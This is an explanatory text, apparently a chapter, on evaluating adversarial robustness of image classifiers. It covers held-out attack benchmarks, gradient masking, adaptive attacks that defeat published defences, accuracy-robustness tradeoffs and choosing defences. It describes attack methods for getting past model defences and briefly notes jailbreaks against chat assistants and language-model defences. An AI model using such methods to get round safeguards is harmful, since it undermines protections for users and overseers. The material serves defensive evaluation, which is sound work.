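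2. Set some attacks aside for tuning the defence, and hold out the others until the end.
3. Run each held-out attack at several strengths.
4. Report the worst result as well as the average.
5. Attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works.

### Fixing the claim and holding attacks out

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a complete robustness claim: 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031 (about 8 steps out of 255) and the attacker has full access to the model. They advise against limiting the attacker's computing time, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

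Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a few things secret, provided each is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model. For example, the defender may hide random noise drawn afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector added to the model's output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A claim of robustness to unforeseen attacks should also list every attack the developer used. ImageNet-UA, a benchmark by Kang and colleagues, makes this simple by reserving certain attacks for testing. The first version reserved six: elastic warps, fog, snow, changes to a compressed JPEG image, a striped texture called Gabor noise, and $L_1$ changes. Developers could train on anything else, including the usual $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks.

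### The UAR score

A test at one strength can mislead. In the first ImageNet-UA study, a network trained on $L_2$ changes seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed on larger ones. The benchmark's score, Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR), therefore combines six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$ of an attack $A$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

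$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the tested model's accuracy under the attack. $\mathrm{ATA}$, the reference value, is the best accuracy a standard network reached at that strength after adversarial training on the same attack.

| Accuracy (%) at strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 45 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 120 |
| Reference | 85 | 75 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 300 |

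In this invented example, the UAR is $100 \times 120/300 = 40$, which means the model has 40% of the accuracy that training on the attack would have given it. Dividing by the reference makes scores comparable between attacks of different difficulty.

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet categories, using eight attacks at various strengths. The last column below shows the mean UAR over the six reserved attacks.

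| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR on $L_\infty$ | UAR on $L_2$ | Average on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| $L_\infty$, strength 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, strength 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

As in the earlier comparison of strengths 4 and 16, stronger $L_\infty$ training raised the score on $L_\infty$ attacks but lowered the held-out average. Between strengths 4 and 32, the score on $L_2$ attacks, which are also small pixel changes, fell by 31.7 points, three times as much as the held-out average did. The best held-out average in the table was 50.7, far below what training on each attack achieves, where the best score was above 80 for every attack.

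These scores may somewhat overstate the models' robustness. Each test attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class, and a model that resists such an attack may still fail against an attacker who is satisfied with any wrong class.

### Eighteen new attacks, and what an average hides

The later version of ImageNet-UA has 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Kaufmann and colleagues reserve eight for testing and the other 11 for tuning defences. They also replace UAR with a simpler score, UA2, which is the average accuracy under the eight test attacks at a single strength. They offer three strengths and normally use the middle one, after a study with human participants to check that the altered images keep their meaning.

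| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Lowest accuracy under one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% (snow) |
| ViT-base, $L_\infty$ training | 76.8% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-base, $L_\infty$ training | 76.1% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, $L_2$ training | 56.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |

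ConvNeXt-V2-large has a higher average than the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but an attacker who knows about the JPEG attack can defeat ConvNeXt-V2-large on every image. Kaleidoscope is the most damaging attack on all three adversarially trained networks.

The benchmark also gives an independent check on some of the methods that train on stand-ins. On 100 categories, perceptual adversarial training had a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on ordinary pixel limits. That 3.6-point lead is about half the lead it had on the attacks its own developers chose. Adding variation regularization to perceptual training raised its UA2 to 29.5%.

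Combining methods helped more. On CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ training with a limit of 8 steps scored 41.4%, PixMix alone scored 15.0%, and the two together scored 47.4%. The combination also had higher clean accuracy than $L_\infty$ training alone (87.1% against 84.3%). Kaufmann and colleagues report a larger gain, from 21.4% to 51.1%, for a network that learned to resist several norms at once. However, in another table they report 45.8% for a network of the same design trained only on $L_2$ changes, so much of that gain may reflect a weak baseline.

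The lowest accuracy under any single attack can overstate a model's robustness. Suppose a test set has four images, and one attack causes errors on the first two while another causes errors on the last two. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image causes errors on all four. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it, as Laidlaw and colleagues later did for their perceptually trained networks.

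### Gradient masking

All these attacks follow the model's gradient, so they can fail even when the model is not robust. This happens with gradient masking, where a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but the damaging inputs still exist.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how a model can have a zero gradient and still be vulnerable to attack. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value from 0.66 to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient there is zero. But raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, and enough flipped digits can change the prediction.

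The defence's developers attacked it with a method designed for such codes, which left it with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by using a smooth version of the encoding with BPDA, the gradient approximation that later evaluations applied to diffusion purifiers. For defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

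| Defence | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was the stronger of the two defences that did not mask gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy.

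Five results in a test suggest masking:

- Attacks that take one gradient step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling near an image finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger permitted change does not make the attack more successful.

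In each case, the attack that should be stronger has done no better than a weaker one, so it probably isn't working properly. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Images designed to fool a different network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model reduced it only to 80%.

A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. After other researchers had begun to treat the list as proof that a defence was sound, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Failing a check is still a good reason to distrust a result.

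### Attacking the finished defence

By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences with their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without using new techniques. A common mistake by the defences' developers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

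Many of the failed evaluations maximized the wrong quantity. Suppose a defence rejects any input with a negative detector score, and the attacker maximizes the sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score. Even a perfect search would prefer an input with a loss of 10 and a score of −1 (total 9), which the defence rejects, to one with a loss of 1 and a score of 1 (total 2), which might succeed. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. Against detectors, they often searched for a small change to an image that made its hidden-layer activations similar to those of an unaltered image from another class.

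They also advise keeping the attack simple. If one component of a complicated defence provides most of its apparent robustness, attacking that component may be enough. A weak attack does further harm when the developer also trains on it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

No single attack worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks also got past 12 recent defences for language models.

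### Can the tester trust the attack?

Even a well-known attack can fail because of the software that runs it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same number of queries. For each network, they combined the best results of all the attacks into a curve of accuracy against attack strength. An attack's optimality score measures how close its curve is to the combined curve, with 100% for a perfect match.

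On CIFAR-10, a strong attack called APGD had an optimality of 90.9% when run from one software library and 26% when run from another. If a model had 90% clean accuracy and an average accuracy of 30% under the best known attacks across the range of strengths, the first version would put that average at about 35% and the second at about 74%. The difference can come from details as minor as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A developer should therefore first run the attack on a model with published results and check that it reproduces them.

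In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measure accuracy at every attack strength by searching for the smallest change to each image that causes a mistake. If the smallest changes for four images are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5, accuracy is 75% at a strength of 0.3 and 25% at a strength of 1. They run several such attacks, divide a fixed number of queries among them, and keep the smallest change found for each image.

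The mixture of attacks was chosen using 17 defended models and tested on 13 others. At the strengths benchmarks normally use, the mixture was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models for $L_2$ changes, on 10 for $L_1$ changes and on 5 for $L_\infty$ changes. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model whose accuracy under $L_2$ attack was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the mixture.

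Attack strength also affects which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ strength, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. The norm matters too, since the defence that ranked first against $L_\infty$ changes ranked 16th against $L_2$ changes.

More queries can only lower a model's measured accuracy. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting a new defence early if its accuracy in a test with few queries is already below that of an established one. This saves computation, but it doesn't prove that the established defence is better, because a stronger attack might lower its accuracy too. Their method includes no gradient-free attacks, so they say it does not faithfully test defences that mask gradients.

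### Random perturbations as a separate test

If no one is trying to cause errors, the worst case may matter less than how often random changes do. The probabilistic robustness of a prediction is the chance that it stays correct when a random perturbation $\delta$ is added to the input:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big].$$

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 229 models from 13 training methods. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, and the AutoAttack column counts all images.

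| Training | Clean accuracy | Uniform noise up to 0.03 | Uniform noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The ordinary network keeps nearly all its correct predictions under mild noise but loses all of them under attack, so a high probabilistic score is not evidence of security.

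Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but this is less clear when images that the network misclassifies without noise are also counted. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network gets right both with and without noise. Under mild noise, that share is 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for adversarial training. Under strong noise, it is 44.6% for ordinary training and 79.5% for adversarial training. A developer who expects only mild noise would do better with ordinary training, or with training on random noise, which gives 93.3%.

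### Attacks outside the sample

Held-out attacks are a sample of the attacks someone might use, so results on them don't bound the worst case. Suppose the eight ImageNet-UA attacks were a random sample and a model resisted all of them. If 31% of all possible attacks could defeat the model, a random sample of eight would still include none of those attacks about 5% of the time, and a real attacker would look for one of them. A certificate does bound the worst case, but only for the set of changes it covers.

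Kaufmann and colleagues chose the eight attacks for variety and effectiveness, not at random. They considered only attacks that can be optimized with gradients and that work on any image dataset, which excludes, for example, a physical sticker on a road sign. They also require every defence to let the attacks compute gradients.

Held-out attacks also become less informative with use. If a developer tries 20 designs and keeps the one with the highest ImageNet-UA score, the benchmark's eight attacks have influenced the choice of design even though no model trained on them. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. If the developer changes the defence afterwards, the next attack has to target the changed defence. A developer can also ask someone outside the project to write a new attack once the design is final.

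## Choosing between a named attack and a broader uncertainty set

After testing on held-out attacks, a developer is often left with two defences that have different strengths. In a hypothetical example, defence A was trained on one named attack and defence B on a broader set of changes.

| Accuracy | On the named attack | On other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 70% | 20% |
| Defence B | 50% | 50% |

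If the named attack makes up a share $p$ of all attacks, A's average accuracy is $70p + 20(1-p)$ percent, which exceeds B's 50% when $p$ is above 60%. An attacker who is free to choose will never use the named attack, so A's accuracy falls to 20% while B's stays at 50%.

A developer who trains a model against a named attack can say exactly what the defence resists, and anyone can test the claim. All of the training goes towards a threat that exists. Training against a named attack is the better choice if most attackers run the same downloaded script and can't write another.

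But $p$ usually comes from records of attacks made before A was in use. Once A blocks the named attack, attackers have a reason to switch to another, so deploying A lowers $p$. Natural failures are also hard to name in advance, since rain, glare and a new camera can all appear in the same week.

B may train partly on changes that nobody will make, which can lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Suppose A is right on 90% of unaltered inputs and B on 80%, and attackers always avoid the named attack. B then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 25% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, B does less harm overall once attacks exceed about 3% of inputs.

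### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of clean accuracy is inherent. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where it is. The task has two classes, +1 and −1, and one strong feature that equals the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak feature is nearly useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time. When the class is +1, an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the average from about 0.03 to about −0.03, and its sign is then almost always wrong. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

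No other rule avoids the problem. After the attack, an input from class +1 usually looks like an ordinary input from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label at least 80% of them correctly, which in this example means labeling them −1. That label is wrong for the attacked input, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%. More training data would not raise either limit. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

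Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image collections are different. On CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. The attack is too small to bring an image closer to another class, so a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would be both accurate and robust. They attribute the tradeoff seen in practice to current training methods, which leave a large gap between accuracy on training and test images.

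Both results are correct, but they concern different data. In the constructed task the classes overlap, and changing all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 moves an input by a Euclidean distance of 6, which is the distance between the two class centres in those features. The CIFAR-10 gap also limits how broad a perturbation set can be. If each pixel value could move by more than about 27 steps out of 255, the closest two differently labelled images could be changed into the same image, and no classifier could label both correctly under attack.

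*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that a robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two classes and classifiers of unlimited flexibility. If the best boundary without attacks is smooth, the best boundary under attack lies within a distance of it proportional to the attack size $\varepsilon$. If it has corners, the distance is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. So robustness need not move the boundary far. But with finite data, the proof needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples for $d$ features, where $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and only ten features, that is between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ examples.

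In practice, more data and computation have reduced the loss of clean accuracy without removing it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network mostly on synthetic images and reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images, where the best ordinary networks are close to 100%. They estimate that matching human accuracy under attack would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what they used. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

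Bartoldson and colleagues also found that even a precisely named perturbation set can include impossible cases, where the expected answer is wrong. They used the standard attack, which changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and from those reviews the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Some clearly showed a different kind of object.

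### Training against several attacks at once

A developer who can name three attacks might train on all three. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes two ways to do this. The "max" strategy applies every attack to each training image and trains on the most damaging result, while the "avg" strategy trains on all the results.

Robustness to one kind of attack can provably conflict with robustness to another. In a task with one strong feature and many weak ones, a small change to every feature defeats the weak ones, while an $L_1$ attack can use its whole budget to flip the strong one. No classifier for this task does better than random guessing when its accuracy is averaged over both kinds of attack.

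The conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against small $L_\infty$ changes reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and a network trained against $L_1$ changes reached 66.2% against those. A single network trained on both with the max strategy reached 61.1% when the attacker could pick the better attack for each image, compared with the 66.2% it could have reached without any conflict. An attacker can also blend two attacks, for instance a weaker pixel change with a smaller rotation. Blending lowered the accuracy of a network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%.

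Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, improve the search for perturbations. Their method, multi steepest descent, tries one step of each kind of attack, keeps whichever raises the loss most, and continues from there. The resulting perturbation can use the whole combined set instead of staying with one kind of change. In the last column of their CIFAR-10 results, an image counts as correct only if the network resists all the attacks on it.

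| Training | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $L_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max strategy | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg strategy | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training on $L_\infty$ changes alone, multi steepest descent lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and accuracy against the $L_\infty$ attack by 3 points, but raised accuracy against all three attacks together by 31 points. That is a very good trade for anyone who expects all three. It is little evidence of robustness to fog or polygons, though, and on ImageNet, training on two kinds of pixel change barely helped against held-out attacks.

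The simpler strategies were also unreliable. The max strategy did better than the avg strategy on handwritten digits, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Both teams found that training digit networks on several attacks could mask their gradients, so a developer who trains this way should also test with attacks that don't use gradients.

### Training at the wrong strength

Naming an attack also means specifying its strength. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) used CIFAR-10 images to train a separate ResNet-18 at each of five attack strengths, then tested every network at all five. Strength is the largest permitted change to a pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

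| Training strength | Tested at 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Hou and Liu stress that each network does best, or nearly best, against attacks of the strength it was trained on. The table also shows that underestimating attack strength is worse than overestimating it. A developer who trains at 8 and meets attacks of strength 1 loses 6.5 points compared with the right choice, while one who trains at 1 and meets attacks of strength 8 loses 22.6. If attacks are rare, however, the 9-point difference in clean accuracy between these two networks may matter more than either loss.

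Keeping a separate network for each strength quickly adds parameters, so Hou and Liu also trained a single network that takes the strength as an extra input and rescales its hidden features to match. Given the correct strength, it did at least as well as the best network in the table at every strength except zero, with about a fifth of the parameters of five separate networks.

The operator doesn't know a real attack's strength in advance, and if the strength input is set to 0, accuracy under an attack of strength 8 drops to 11.7%. Setting the input permanently to 8 is safer. The network then scored 87.4% on unaltered images and 45.2% at strength 8, better on both than the network trained only at 8. This gain may not carry over to other data. In a test with a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-category dataset, the flexible version scored 21.8% at strength 8, far below the 39.6% of the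 version trained for that strength.

### Training costs and running costs

Some methods are expensive to train, others to run.

| Method | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with known groups | Less than 5% extra time | No extra work |
| Adversarial training on one attack | About 9 times the computation per update | No extra work |
| Max or avg training on several attacks | Grows in proportion to the number of attacks | No extra work |
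| Randomized smoothing | Training on noisy images | About 100 passes to predict, 10,000 or more to certify |
| Basic diffusion purification | None if a suitable diffusion model exists | About 2.5 seconds per ImageNet image |

The factor of 9 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues and applies to the usual ten-step attack. Training on a broad set doesn't always take longer than training on a list of attacks. On CIFAR-10, perceptual adversarial training was much faster than training on four named attacks. For a busy service, the compute needed for each prediction soon matters most. Purifying a million images a day at 2.5 seconds each would keep about 29 processors busy around the clock.

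Adversarial training can also make other people's models easier to attack. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, built attacks on one set of ImageNet models and tried them on others. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.1% accuracy when the attacks were built on ordinary models, but only 13.2% when they were built on other adversarially trained models. A company that publishes a robust model may therefore be helping attackers fool its competitors' models, and perhaps its own next model.

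### Updating the model as attacks become known

A developer can also start with the best available defence and repair it when a new attack appears. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this adversarial resilience. They argue for it partly because broad defences do so badly in the worst case: in a benchmark with many kinds of attack, the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy under the most damaging one. A resilient defence meets four conditions:

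- It keeps its accuracy on attacks it has already seen.
- It has some resistance to a new attack from the start, though the developer may tolerate more errors here.
- Within a stated time, it resists the new attack as well as the old ones.
- Its clean accuracy stays high throughout.

In the opening example, suppose attackers use a new attack for 30 days and an update raises A's accuracy on it from 20% to 70%. A's average accuracy over the 30 days is above B's 50% only if the update arrives in less than 12 days. B can receive updates too, so a developer who expects a new attack every month has a good reason to start with B.

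Updating the model is hard because the developer sees the altered input but usually not the original or its correct label. Attackers who know that the model learns from its inputs can feed it misleading ones (poisoning). Training on the new attack may make the model lose its resistance to old ones, and a quick repair has to work from few examples. Dai and colleagues therefore also define an easier problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the developer learns how the new attack works, perhaps from a published paper. The developer can then apply the attack to the original training data, which is already labeled and which attackers haven't tampered with.

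An update comes too late if the first successful attack does irreversible damage, such as by making a car drive through a stop sign. It also comes too late if nobody notices the attack, or if the model runs on devices that rarely receive new software. In those cases, the developer has to rely on the protection the model had when it was deployed.

### A decision procedure

These considerations suggest an order of questions:

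1. Is anyone choosing inputs to cause errors? If not, describe the natural shifts and leave worst-case attacks out of training.
2. Which changes leave the correct answer the same? Remove the others from the set, along with changes that can't happen.
3. Which attacks or shifts are likely enough to name, and how easily could an attacker switch? Train a narrow and a broad candidate, then compare them on clean inputs, on the named changes and on held-out ones.
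4. How long would it take to notice a failure and repair it, and could the damage be undone?
5. If an update would come too late, what else limits the harm? The options include a certificate, abstention and a safeguard outside the model.

Suppose a lender expects self-employed applicants to grow from 10% to 30% of the total. Most applicants aren't trying to fool the lending model, so adversarial training on small changes to every field would mostly guard against cases that never occur. An uncertainty set that lets only the shares of labelled groups change suits this better than a chi-square ball and is easier to explain. The lender should use recent applications from each group to compare training on this set with simple data balancing.

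Updates would come late, because a borrower may take a year or more to default. A recession could also make the same kind of applicant less likely to repay, which changing the shares of the groups does not cover. The lender could model this as a separate shift, with higher default rates within each group, and have a person review applications when the decision changes between scenarios. Applicants inflating their stated incomes would be a named attack, and checking payslips would probably work better against it than retraining.

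A road-sign classifier has to handle both snow and stickers that people put on signs, and a single error can kill someone, so the broader defence is better from the start. Its developer could begin with a large pretrained model, vary the training images, and train on several named changes together, including patches, rotations and changes of colour. The uncertainty set still needs limits. If a sticker turns the 3 on a 30 sign into an 8, a human driver would also read 80, so the model can't be expected to recover the original from the picture alone, though a map of speed limits could catch the error. Small-radius certificates cover too little to settle the choice of defence, and abstaining helps only if the car has a safe response, such as slowing down.

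A public chat assistant is the clearest case for updating. Its users constantly invent new jailbreaks, so a defence trained on last month's prompts is like defence A after the attackers switch. Training against harmful outputs can give some protection from the first day. Because the assistant runs on the company's servers, the company can collect successful attacks, add them to the training data and release a repaired model quickly. Before each release, the company should repeat the old attacks, run new adaptive ones, and count how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

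For most failures, such as an insulting reply, a fix within days is probably soon enough. But nobody can recall instructions for making a weapon once a user has a copy. For the small group of outputs like these, the company should accept more mistaken refusals and add a separate filter that checks answers before the user sees them.
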